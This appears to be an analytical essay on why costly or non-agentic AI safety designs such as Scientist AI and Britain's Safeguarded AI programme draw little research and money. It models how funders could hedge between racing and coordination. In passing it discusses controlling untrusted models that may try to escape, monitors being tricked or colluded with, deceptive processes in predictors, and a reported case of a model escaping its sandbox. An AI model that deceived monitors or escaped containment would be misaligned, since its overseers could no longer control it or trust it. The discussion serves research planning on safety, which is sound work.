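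Companies therefore seem to have favoured research that helped them commercially, which is a stricter condition than avoiding research that would hurt them. The count excludes unpublished work, assigns each paper to one category, and misses some of DeepMind's research on interactions between AI systems. But these limitations are unlikely to explain a difference of 31 papers to two.

Work on controlling untrusted AI grew soon afterwards. Redwood Research, a non-profit, developed methods to limit the damage a model can do, on the assumption that it may be trying to escape control. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind and staff at the UK AI Security Institute had endorsed this approach by May 2025. Control methods let companies keep their agents, which fits the competitiveness explanation. But a small group could also test these methods on existing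 models, so their success fits at least one rival explanation equally well.

### Other reasons to work on something else

Some researchers may have avoided non-agentic AI because they doubted it would be safe. Hubinger thought microscope AI and STEM AI would both probably be malign if developers could train them to perfection. For microscope AI, he relied on Christiano's argument that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive processes with aims of their own. Hubinger added that this might never happen in a real system, and that transparency tools might prevent it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Gillen doubted whether useful systems could do without goals. A researcher who shares these doubts has a good reason to work on something else even if the alignment tax is zero.

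Doubts about safety do not explain why other approaches did so much better. Hubinger also considered training an agent by reinforcement learning and checking it with transparency tools, and thought the checks would probably miss an actively deceptive model. Reinforcement learning became central to the industry anyway. Commercial value clearly outweighed this kind of doubt for companies, but the doubts may have mattered much more to independent researchers, who sell nothing.

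The lack of convenient experiments probably also explains much of the neglect. A researcher studying how a language model represents a concept can download a model and start the same day. Testing Scientist AI properly requires training a model from scratch on relabelled data, and Conjecture could not afford to train the model it wanted. Schut and colleagues could look for new chess ideas in AlphaZero partly because they had access to the program. This explanation fits oracles less well, since Armstrong and O'Rourke tested one on a very small network.

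Withheld details can explain only some of the neglect, because they mainly affected cognitive emulation and Scientist AI. Proposals for oracles, microscope AI and AI services had been public for years.

The concentration of jobs, models and computing power in a few companies has a much wider effect. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), corporate research is increasingly dominant and concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. This explanation partly overlaps with the competitiveness explanation. The companies concentrate on agents because they compete to sell them, so competition affects the research through hiring and access to models, even when researchers disagree with the competitiveness requirement. But a monopoly that earned its money from agents would have much the same reason to study them.

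Habit may also contribute to the neglect. Ngo expected researchers to be biased against designs that do not treat AI as a single agent, even equally good ones, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. Such a bias is plausible, but it would be hard to distinguish from an honest judgement that agents are more useful. Christiano's 2017 essay described alignment research as short of time and labour rather than ideas. In such a field, most ideas will get little work, including some that nobody has a reason to reject.

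### What surveys and decisions reveal

If the competitiveness requirement is the main cause of the neglect, agendas that would make AI much less competitive should have trouble getting funding, and non-agentic ideas that would make it only slightly less competitive should do fairly well. We would also expect people who decline to work on a design to mention how much competitiveness it gives up. The available evidence only partly supports these predictions.

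Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked roughly 125 alignment researchers which directions they found promising. The respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations of what models can do and how they behave, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, which in this survey included provably safe architectures. Yet they generally did not think that existing research was on track to solve alignment or that it covered the plausible approaches well.

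The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons. Berg and colleagues suspected that researchers preferred interpretability and evaluations because these offered quick, measurable and prestigious progress, an explanation that does not involve the alignment tax. This is only a guess, from people whose company promotes neglected approaches. The respondents were also mostly volunteers who had seen a post on LessWrong.

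O'Brien and colleagues came closer to measuring reasons, because they asked about importance and tractability separately. Their 53 respondents, about a tenth of the experts they invited, rated only the areas they knew. For importance, the researchers asked whether solving an area's main problems and implementing the solutions would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. For tractability, they asked whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. They then multiplied the two average scores, each out of five, to get an area's "promise".

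The survey had no area specifically about non-agentic designs. The closest was "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which included Bayesian oracles of the kind Bengio proposes along with other designs, some of which plan and act. It ranked 45th out of 76 areas, scoring 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
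| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Control of untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 15 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 13.06 | 45 |

Tractability explains most of the difference in rank between control and verifiable architectures. If the experts had rated verifiable architectures as tractable as control, the area would have risen to about 18th place. Experts rated importance on the assumption that somebody implements the solution, so those ratings largely exclude the worry that competitors would refuse to use it. The low tractability score suggests that experts doubted a modest grant could achieve much, which supports the explanation about experiments more than the one about competitiveness. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their budget and two-year limit may disadvantage long or expensive research.

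The average also hides the widest disagreement in the survey, which was over the importance of verifiable architectures. Twelve experts rated it, and only two sets of whole-number scores fit the published average and variance. In both sets, seven or eight experts gave five out of five, and three or four gave one or two. The average was middling because some experts thought the area extremely important and others thought it would hardly help. A funder who follows average scores will tend to pass over areas like this, even though a few determined supporters might be enough to make progress.

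Governments have funded some agendas despite a likely loss of performance. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Delaney and colleagues cited it as evidence that the area would receive a lot of attention even if companies ignored it. LawZero later won support from Canada and Germany. These decisions show that funders with no AI product to sell may accept a likely loss of performance. They are weaker evidence that governments will pay for a design that everyone agrees is uncompetitive, because Bengio thinks LawZero's design need not cost more.

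The non-agentic idea closest to being easy to adopt was the 2023 proposal to use language models as predictors, which at first required little beyond careful prompts and fine-tuning. If it attracted much less work than equally easy methods for agents, something other than difficulty must have put people off. This comparison is an imperfect test because, within about two years, the industry's turn to reinforcement learning made the proposal hard to adopt.

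People who turned away from an agenda gave varied reasons. MIRI moved away from agent foundations, a theoretical programme to define ideas such as agency and optimisation precisely, because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. That reason amounts to a lack of date competitiveness. Agent foundations is not a design for non-agentic AI, but Delaney and colleagues classify it as safety by design. The anonymous critics who advised donors against Conjecture mainly cited its research record and leadership. Bengio told Wiblin that companies are too busy competing to try his method, but this is his account of their reasons, not the companies' own. Grantmakers' notes on rejected applications would be better evidence than these accounts, since grantmakers have to compare a costly agenda with the alternatives.

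On this evidence, competition explains a lot about what companies study and how proponents changed their designs. The competitiveness requirement, as a belief about which research is worthwhile, probably explains less. Among independent researchers, doubts about safety and the difficulty of running a useful experiment seem at least as important.

### How a judgement can make itself true

Even a mistaken belief that a design is uncompetitive can become true if it discourages research. When nobody works on the design, nobody measures how competitive it is or finds ways to improve it. The next person to consider it sees a seemingly uncompetitive design with no results, and has even more reason to choose something else.

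Neglect could leave a safe method much more expensive than it would be with more research. Suppose the method starts out costing twice as much as the usual one, and each doubling of the research on it removes a fifth of the remaining extra cost. After ten doublings, the extra cost falls from 100 percent to about 11 percent. Ten doublings mean roughly a thousand times as much research as at the start, so a small pilot project would not achieve this reduction.

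Meanwhile the popular method keeps improving. If two methods cost the same today and researchers halve the cost of only one of them each year, the other will be eight times as expensive after three years. Anyone who compares them then will conclude that the neglected method is uncompetitive, although the whole gap comes from the neglect. The same problem affects comparisons between today's general models and a hypothetical STEM AI, because companies have spent many years and large sums on general models.

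Expert opinion can reinforce the pattern. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers predicted very accurately which directions their colleagues would favour. Most respondents were under 30, and a young researcher who knows what colleagues think of a topic may hesitate to build a career on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that funders would favour visible laboratories and popular approaches over less publicised work that might do more good. But they built their own list largely from existing literature and mainly invited researchers who had published on the listed areas, a method that finds few experts to rate an approach with few papers. They had to leave 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because too few people had rated them. One was whole-brain emulation, an old proposal for safer AI.

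However, proponents of a bad idea can always blame neglect and say that more research would have saved it. The best reply is that small early tests can expose a hopeless design before anyone puts much work into it. Simple arithmetic is enough to rule out some designs without a test. If people must approve each of a million small decisions a day, the system will be too slow, and further research will help only if it removes most of the approvals.

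For other designs, researchers could build small versions in three sizes and compare each with an ordinary system on the same budget. If the safe system needs 40 percent more computing power at the smallest size, 30 percent at the next and 22 percent at the largest, it may deserve a bigger test. If the figures are 40, 55 and 75 percent, the funder has a good reason to stop. The trend matters more than the first figure, which partly reflects how little work the design has received.

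Such tests can mislead, because some abilities appear only in large systems and engineers often make a clumsy first version much cheaper. They also cannot show whether rivals would respect an agreement to use the safer design. They are more useful for rejecting designs than for proving that one will compete, but that is enough to break the circle in many cases. If each comparison cost $1 million, the $10 million in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues would pay for ten, and the funder could abandon the worst designs based on results rather than reputation.

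## Where researchers and money go in 2025 and 2026

Surveys show what experts think of each research area, but not how many people work in it. Two counts from 2025 suggest that only a few percent of technical AI safety work goes to non-agentic AI or to other designs with a large alignment tax. Britain's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the main public investment in such a design, but it has since shifted towards software security.

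### Counting the researchers

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Three years earlier the estimates were 300 and 100. McAleese found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, and estimated their staff numbers from their websites. The technical list has 67 active organisations with 604 people.

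These are people at organisations known for AI safety, and many others work on it elsewhere. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that the list omits much university research and many Chinese groups, and put the centre's own technical staff at about 18, compared with McAleese's 10. The list also overcounts in places. A commenter from a Cambridge research centre thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 non-technical staff listed for that centre worked on relevant topics.

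Company safety staff are the hardest to count. McAleese lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, or 90 in total. The research firm Arb Research estimates in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on iterative alignment, which means repeatedly adjusting a model to improve its outputs. The two figures differ mainly because someone who trains a chatbot to follow instructions could be doing safety research, product development or both.

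Arb's review sorts research published in the year to 30 November 2025 into agendas. The reviewers collected more than 2,000 links from preprints, the Alignment Forum and Twitter, kept about 700, and spent around two hours on each agenda. They used only public information and left out policy and misuse. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the work.

### Estimating the share

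McAleese's technical list includes three organisations whose main project was a design with a potentially large alignment tax. LawZero and Conjecture had ten people each, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs Safeguarded AI, had one. Together, the three had 21 of the 604 people on the list, or 3.5 percent.

The figure for ARIA clearly understates the work it supports, because it leaves out the researchers ARIA pays at universities and companies. ARIA's programme is part of a wider agenda called *Guaranteed-Safe AI*. On its page about that agenda, Arb estimates 10 to 100 full-time people and names both ARIA and LawZero. The estimates below use different parts of that range.

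| Who counts as working on costly designs | Their number | All technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero only, with 500 company staff instead of 90 | 10 | 1,014 | 1% |
| LawZero, Conjecture and ARIA | 21 | 604 | 3.5% |
| Conjecture and 30 people on guaranteed-safe AI | 40 | 623 | 6% |
| Conjecture and 100 people on guaranteed-safe AI | 110 | 693 | 16% |

In the last two rows, the total includes the extra people and counts LawZero and ARIA once. The lowest share is the best estimate for strictly non-agentic AI, since much research on guaranteed-safe AI aims to make agents safe. The highest share is probably too high, because it combines the top of Arb's range with a low count of company staff. The share for all costly designs together seems most likely to be between 2 and 7 percent.

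The figure for publications is lower. Arb's review lists 826 outputs across its agendas, counting some more than once. Two are under Scientist AI and five under guaranteed-safe AI, together 0.8 percent of the total. Adding agent foundations, brain-like AI and mild optimisation, which tries to build systems that settle for good enough results, brings the count to 27, or 3.3 percent. By comparison, the review lists 57 outputs on finding faults in current models by attacking them and 22 on controlling untrusted AI.

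A commenter from AE Studio found that the three outputs the list gives for its programme had invented titles. A few such errors would hardly change the shares, but the choice of categories could change them a lot. About a quarter of the outputs concern interpretability, and microscope AI would need the same tools. Counting all of that research as work on microscope AI would make non-agentic AI one of the largest parts of the field. But most researchers use these tools to inspect chatbots and agents, so it makes more sense to leave that research out.

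Arb Research also recorded how optimistic each agenda is. It classified guaranteed-safe AI as an approach for the worst case, while methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning are meant for the average case. The small share for guaranteed-safe AI therefore means few people work on this kind of protection against a very capable and hostile system.

The 2025 figures are already out of date because Conjecture has closed and ARIA has changed direction. McAleese found that technical staff had been growing by 21 percent a year. At that rate, the total would reach about 730 by late 2026, and LawZero alone would need about 26 people to match the three organisations' combined share of 3.5 percent. Its new public funding could easily pay for that many.

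### Money and computing power

Money is harder to divide by agenda, because Arb's review names some funders but seldom includes the amounts they spend on each one. If each of McAleese's 604 people costs $200,000 a year, the technical field costs about $120 million a year. Safeguarded AI's £59 million, spread from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, is roughly $22 million a year. If that comes on top of the $120 million, the programme accounts for about 15 percent of the total, far more than ARIA's share of the staff. LawZero's government funding would further raise the share for costly designs.

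That comparison leaves out computing power and the high salaries at the leading companies, where most spending on iterative alignment takes place. If 500 company researchers each used ten times as much computing power as each of 100 researchers elsewhere, the smaller group would make up a sixth of the researchers but have about 2 percent of the computing power. For a design that needs a model trained from scratch, as Scientist AI does, the number of researchers is a poor guide to whether the work can succeed.

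### What Anthropic asked others to study

In 2025 Anthropic's alignment team published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of problems it would like other researchers to work on. The team started by asking what research people can do today that will help AI developers make future systems safe. The list's main topics are measuring capabilities and alignment, understanding how models think, controlling untrusted models, supervising models that know more than their supervisors, and resisting attacks.

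None of these topics is a design for non-agentic AI. Anthropic does not require methods to be cheap, but its emphasis on usefulness to developers has a similar effect. A company that sells agents can use a better way to test or monitor them much sooner than it can use a different kind of AI. Many of the suggested projects also need only existing models.

Some of the topics still overlap with LawZero's work. Anthropic wants better monitors to screen what an untrusted AI system does, and warns that a monitor might fail exactly when the system misbehaves, because the system has tricked it or is colluding with it. A predictor with no goals would have no reason to collude, though the system might still trick it. Anthropic also wants ways to tell whether a model is being honest when people can't check its answer. A researcher could therefore work on parts of Scientist AI within Anthropic's list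 of topics, but the list doesn't include building the whole system.

Anthropic compiled the list from problems that team members thought were important, and called it a "tasting menu" rather than a complete agenda. The list shows which problems came to mind when people at a leading company thought about what would be useful, but the absence of non-agentic AI doesn't show that Anthropic considered and rejected it.

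### From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI grew out of a design that David Dalrymple, a software engineer known online as davidad, published in late 2022. In his Open Agency Architecture, AI systems would first help people write down existing scientific knowledge as a mathematical model of the world. More powerful systems would then solve engineering problems, and a checker would test their solutions against the model and a formal statement of what people wanted.

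Dalrymple accepted Nate Soares's criticism that such plans avoid the central problem of alignment, if that problem means building a system humanity could defer to forever. He called his plan a compromise, motivated by the lack of time and theory for anything better.

ARIA, a British government agency that funds risky research, later made Dalrymple a programme director and adopted his idea. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme's original thesis, Dalrymple called the design a "gatekeeper". The finished product could be an agent that acts without human approval, so the design does not count as non-agentic AI. The extra work is proving that the agent is safe before anyone uses it.

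For example, suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. The gatekeeper needs three things:

- a world model, which describes how demand, the weather, power stations and cables affect each other;
- a specification, which might require that the chance of the system harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing stays below 1 in 10,000;
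- a checker, which approves the system only if it receives a valid proof that the system meets the specification in every situation the model allows.

Existing general models would help build all of this. Systems of roughly human ability would draft the world model and specification, and experts would review every change. A much more capable system could search for the proof. People would not have to trust that system, because a simple checking program, itself proved correct by people, would reject any false proof, however capable the system that wrote it. A further training process would produce grid controllers whose properties are easier to prove.

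Ordinary testing gives a weaker guarantee. If a controller passes 30,000 random tests without a failure, its owner can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs, but only under conditions like those in the tests. A proof also covers conditions that nobody tested, but it depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out the possibility of two power lines failing in the same storm, the checker may approve a controller that causes a blackout when that happens. Dalrymple therefore also proposed monitoring the system in use for signs that reality no longer matches the model.

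### The commercial case

Dalrymple wrote that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". He organised the programme around three objections he wanted to disprove: that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that meeting such a specification would cost too much, and that customers would buy ordinary AI anyway. One team would answer the second objection by building a controller that performed better than uncertified ones, at least in simulation. Another would answer the third by getting an organisation to use a safeguarded system in its daily operations.

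He looked for customers in industries where mistakes are expensive, such as electricity, telecommunications, clinical trials and supply chains. These industries hesitate to use AI because it is unreliable, so a proof of safety could be a selling point. The early applications also had to involve well-understood science and outcomes that are predictable in principle. These restrictions make success more likely but exclude a lot of valuable work. In a discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic doubted that anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI system would not exploit it. The critic also asked how much economically valuable work the approach could cover if developers limited it to tasks they could verify.

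Dalrymple roughly assumed that in a successful programme, developers would use superhuman AI only inside safeguarded systems for ten years and earn 16.9 percent of what unrestricted AI would have earned, an alignment tax of 83 percent. After ten years, the safeguarded systems would have made the world safe enough to remove the restriction. At an annual discount rate of 5.33 percent, about 59.5 percent of all future value comes after those ten years. The safe path therefore keeps that 59.5 percent plus 16.9 percent of the other 40.5 percent, or about 66 percent of the total value.

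He then asked whether two competitors would both accept this. He assumes a 50 percent chance of disaster with mainstream AI and 0.6 percent with the safe design. A developer using the safe design beats a mainstream rival only 5 percent of the time, and a developer who loses to a mainstream rival keeps a tenth of the value if there is no disaster. The table shows one developer's expected payoff, where 1 means winning with mainstream AI and avoiding disaster.

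| | Rival chooses the safe design | Rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Developer chooses mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The developer does best to match its rival, choosing the safe design if the rival does and racing if the rival chooses mainstream AI. Both outcomes are stable, so a successful programme would not bring about cooperation by itself, but it would remove the temptation to break an agreement. With these payoffs, the developer should choose the safe design only if it is at least 57 percent sure that its rival will do the same.

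The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster. Dalrymple chose 50 percent to represent maximum uncertainty, not as a forecast. If the developers put the chance below about 34 percent, all else equal, each does better by racing even when the other is careful. The model gives a precise reason why a design with a very large alignment tax might be worth developing, but that reason no longer holds if companies are moderately optimistic about ordinary AI.

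### The change of direction

ARIA's programme began in mid-2024. By April 2025 it had nine British teams preparing applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA also offered £14.2 million for software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

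The machine-learning work was to receive the largest single grant. ARIA (2025) invited organisations to apply by 1 October for £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, but cancelled the grant soon after the deadline. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He argued that a specialised team would add little if general models were about to acquire many of the necessary abilities, and he thought ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants.

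His argument is strongest for writing proofs, because he thought the leading companies would want to train their own models on that kind of task. But the cancelled work also included training controllers that are easy to verify, and companies that sell general models have much less reason to develop those.

ARIA then cancelled the next stage of the grid, supply-chain and similar applications, but let the existing teams finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers would not make dangerous AI openly available, but they did. Eight new projects will share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still accepting proposals for more projects.

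In spring 2026 Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, adds a political reason for the change. The original plan was to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann judged that international agreement on this was now less likely to come in time, and decided to make society more resilient instead. The programme will spend the £18 million on open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write and verify software.

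The new plan requires much less of AI developers. A company can use the tools with its existing agents, without agreement from its rivals. Secure software would also limit the damage that a hostile AI system, or a person using one, could do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* welcomed better software security but said it was "not really an AI safety agenda". This is too dismissive, since breaking into computers is one of the main ways a dangerous system could escape control. But secure software does not show whether an agent's other actions are safe.

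ARIA abandoned its first plan because AI was advancing quickly and agreement looked unlikely, not because a gatekeeper had proved too expensive or too weak. The £18 million grant and the later application projects were supposed to test whether a certified system could outperform an uncertified one and whether a customer would rely on it. Both were cancelled, so the programme will provide much less evidence about how competitive a gatekeeper would be.

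## Does the research portfolio hedge between racing and coordination?

ARIA changed its plan partly because of a judgement about politics, and anyone who funds research on an uncompetitive design has to make a similar one. If developers are racing, they will use only safety techniques that don't put them at a disadvantage, so an uncompetitive design helps only if somebody finds a way to make it competitive. If developers coordinate, they can also use uncompetitive designs. This favours funding competitive techniques, but it doesn't rule out funding uncompetitive designs.

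### A model of the choice

Suppose a funder spends a share *x* of a budget on cheap techniques and a share *y* on costly designs, with *x* + *y* = 1. The probability of a coordinated world is *p*. Research has diminishing returns, so it takes four times the money to get twice the benefit. The funder then wants to maximise

*A*√*x* + *pB*√*y*,

where *A* is the value of research on cheap techniques, which help in both worlds, and *B* is the value of research on costly designs if the world coordinates.

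At the best division, the last dollar does equally well on either side. An extra dollar adds *A*/(2√*x*) if it goes to cheap techniques and *pB*/(2√*y*) if it goes to costly designs. Setting these equal gives *y*/*x* = (*pB*/*A*)², so the best share for costly designs is

*y* = (*pB*)² / (*A*² + (*pB*)²).

| Chance of coordination | *B* = *A* | *B* = 2*A* | *B* = 3*A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
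| 10% | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 20% | 4% | 14% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 69% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *A* or *B*. The shares are mostly small because the formula squares the probability. If the two kinds of research are equally valuable and coordination has a 20 percent chance, costly designs get a twenty-fifth as much money as cheap techniques, not a fifth.

The share of the budget spent on costly designs never falls to zero because the first money on a neglected subject does the most good. With *B* = *A* and *p* = 0.2, moving the first 1 percent of the budget to costly designs gains about four times what it loses. Moving the fifth percent loses slightly more than it gains.

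Without diminishing returns, the funder would have no reason to hedge. It would maximise *Ax* + *pBy* by spending everything on costly designs if *pB* was larger than *A* and everything on cheap techniques if it was smaller. With *B* = 3*A*, the whole budget would move from cheap techniques to costly designs once *p* rose above one third. Someone who dismisses costly designs simply because a race is more likely in effect reasons this way.

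The result also depends on how fast returns diminish. If it takes eight times the money to double the benefit, the 4 percent in the table becomes 8 percent. If each doubling of the money adds the same fixed benefit, it becomes 17 percent. If returns diminish slowly, with the benefit growing as the 0.7 power of the money, it falls to about half a percent.

The square root also assumes that small sums are useful, which is true for theory and small experiments but not for building a complete system. If the technical field costs about $120 million a year, 4 percent is about $5 million, while Bengio expects a frontier-scale model to cost billions. A small share is enough to find out whether a design deserves more money, but not to get it ready for use.

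### Could the research wait for an agreement?

The model assumes that a funder must pay for research now. But an agreement might bring both time and money, so funders could wait for one. If costly designs receive $5 million a year for five years before an agreement and $500 million a year afterwards, the early funding totals $25 million, which the later programme would spend in less than three weeks. The early funding matters only if it buys things that later funding couldn't buy quickly, such as trained researchers, the results of slow experiments and knowledge of which designs to drop.

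The most detailed recent description of a coordinated world strengthens the case for waiting. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview about it, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), co-writer Daniel Kokotajlo said that a decade would probably not be enough to solve alignment if humans did all the research. A few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers of human ability, thinking a hundred times as fast as people. Anything a few dozen people did beforehand would look very small by comparison.

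Somebody would still have to make sure those AI researchers were trustworthy. A predictor that could check their work would have to exist before they started, so research on it can't be left to them. This argument supports early work on something like LawZero's guardrail, but not on most other non-agentic designs.

Early research may also study the wrong kind of system. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a post by one of the scenario's writers, describes a hypothetical long slowdown for safety research before the invention of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Researchers would have had to throw away most of what they learned. The 2023 plan to use language models as predictors is a real example, because it became much more expensive within about two years.

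But an agreement may not last long enough for research that starts late. The same post cites a co-author's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If that risk is the same every year, a design that needs eight years of work after the signing has a 57 percent chance of being ready while the agreement is intact. If earlier research cuts the eight years to three, the chance rises to 81 percent. Five years is a lot for a small programme to save, though saving that much time is more plausible in training people than in building systems.

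Delaying most of the spending therefore makes sense. The work worth doing early is cheap, takes a long time and doesn't depend much on the details of current models. The theory behind Scientist AI fits this description better than a library of small programs written for one generation of language models does.

### Research that makes an agreement likelier

The model also treats *p* as fixed, although research might change it. Governments would give up less by agreeing not to build dangerous AI if they had a safe kind to use instead. In Dalrymple's model of two competing developers, a good enough safe design removes the temptation to break an agreement, provided both developers think ordinary AI is fairly likely to end in disaster.

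Even a small effect on *p* could matter a lot. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a* estimates the chance of a great future at 20 percent without a slowdown, 50 percent with a crude ten-year slowdown that only limits computing power, and 95 percent with a well-run one. On these figures, research that made a well-run slowdown one percentage point more likely, and no slowdown one point less likely, would raise the chance of a great future by three quarters of a point, even if nobody ever used the design. The figures are personal guesses. Kokotajlo, who worked on the same scenario, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if the plan goes ahead.

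The effect can change the best division considerably. In the case where costly designs get 4 percent, suppose that spending the whole budget on them would raise *p* from 20 to 30 percent, with smaller sums following the same square-root rule. Suppose also that coordination is worth 3*A* in itself, because it gives everyone more time. The best share for costly designs then rises from 4 percent to about 27 percent.

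However, this argument favours whatever raises *p* most cheaply, which may not be a new kind of AI. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the first hardware for verifying an agreement between the United States and China would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Such hardware would help with almost any agreement. A non-agentic design might even make agreement less likely if it led political leaders to think safe superintelligence was close and see less reason to stop.

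Governments may also not be waiting for a better AI design. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt led by the United States and China. They believe that it would work technically if governments implemented it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. If they are right, a working safe alternative would help mainly by making politicians more willing to sign, which is possible but untested.

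### If cheap techniques fail

Competitive techniques may not work on very capable systems, whether developers race or coordinate. Let *c* be the chance that they work. If they do, an uncompetitive design adds little, so research on uncompetitive designs matters only if competitive techniques fail. The value of research on competitive techniques is then proportional to *c*, and the value of research on uncompetitive designs, given coordination, is proportional to 1 − *c*. The three columns of the first table correspond to *c* values of one half, one third and one quarter.

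When *p* is 20 percent, someone who gives cheap alignment techniques a 25 percent chance of working should therefore put 26 percent of the budget into costly designs, while someone who gives them an 80 percent chance should put in about 0.25 percent. Much of the disagreement about the budget may come from different estimates of this chance rather than different expectations about politics.

The calculation favors less competitive designs because it assumes they would work. If they have only an even chance of working where competitive techniques fail, the 26 percent drops to 8 percent. Many people who are pessimistic about competitive techniques are also pessimistic about non-agentic AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Nate Soares's view that people who work with AI on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares prefers a complete shutdown.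 Someone who doubts both kinds of research equally has no reason to shift money between them, but does have a reason to spend it on stopping AI development instead.

Coordination could also make cheap techniques work better. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to reassess and perhaps repeat some training runs. Companies in a race will skip these stops, but companies under an agreement could make them. If cheap techniques are twice as valuable in the coordinated world, the 4 percent falls to a little under 3 percent.

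### Scarce researchers

A common objection to costly designs is that they take talented people away from techniques that developers are sure to use. The model already accounts for this loss, because every dollar spent on one side is taken from the other. Raising it as a separate objection counts it twice, unless those people are unusually good at the work they would leave.

Some researchers are probably better suited to the less competitive designs. A specialist in formal proofs may not be much use for testing chatbots. If the people who would work on those designs would do only half as much good on competitive techniques as the average researcher there, moving them loses only half as much. The calculation is then the same as for *B* = 2*A*, and the best share of researchers to assign to the less competitive designs at *p* = 0.2 rises from 4 to 14 percent.

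Total funding can also grow. The public grants to LawZero and Safeguarded AI probably would not otherwise have funded research on cheap techniques. The objection is more serious when applied to people who can lead a research team, because there are few of them and grants don't quickly produce more. If 50 people could lead work on cheap techniques and a new programme hired five of them, that work would lose a tenth of its potential leaders even though the field had more money.

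### Between a race and an agreement

The future will probably fall somewhere between a pure race and full coordination. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described a scale of responses to the risk of misaligned AI, from Plan A, with the most political will, to Plan D, with the least. *AI 2040* uses similar labels and adds a Plan S. The table follows thezvi's summary and adds how much a developer could spend on safety under each plan.

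| Plan | What happens | What a developer could afford |
|---|---|---|
| D | Companies race to superintelligence | Very little |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | 11 to 75% of its resources, with a lead of 1 to 12 months |
| B | The US sabotages rival projects to gain time | More than in C, if the sabotage works |
| A | The US and China agree to slow down | Whatever the agreement requires of everyone |
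| S | Governments shut development down | Nothing to pay for, because nobody builds frontier systems |

The range for Plan C comes from *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, which summarizes the scenario's technical plan for a responsible company and assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. If developers' resources quadruple every year, as in the earlier example with Hubinger's standard, a company with a one-month lead can spend 11 percent of its resources on safety before a rival catches up. With a six-month lead it can spend half, and with a one-year lead three quarters. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

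A design can therefore be usable even if research doesn't eliminate its alignment tax. Cutting the tax from 75 to 30 percent would reduce the necessary lead from a year to about three months. Reducing the tax would not help with a design that stops working above some level of capability.

A company with a large enough lead won't necessarily give up some of it for safety, but OpenAI has shown some willingness to do so. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September, and according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), it said this came "at a real competitive cost". But both pauses were short and followed incidents, whereas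 using a slower kind of AI would be a much longer commitment.

The size of the tax still matters after the leading company has solved alignment for itself. According to the roadmap, competitors would adopt a solution with a low tax. If the tax were high, the leader would have to stay ahead of them despite it, sabotage them, or get governments either to restrain them or to require everyone to use the solution.

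The allocation model can include such a scale by multiplying the value of each type of research by the chance that developers will use it, then making its share proportional to the square of the result. Suppose developers will certainly use cheap techniques, and the chance that they can afford others is 40 percent for moderately costly ones and 10 percent for very costly ones. If all three types are equally valuable, their shares are about 85, 14 and 1 percent.

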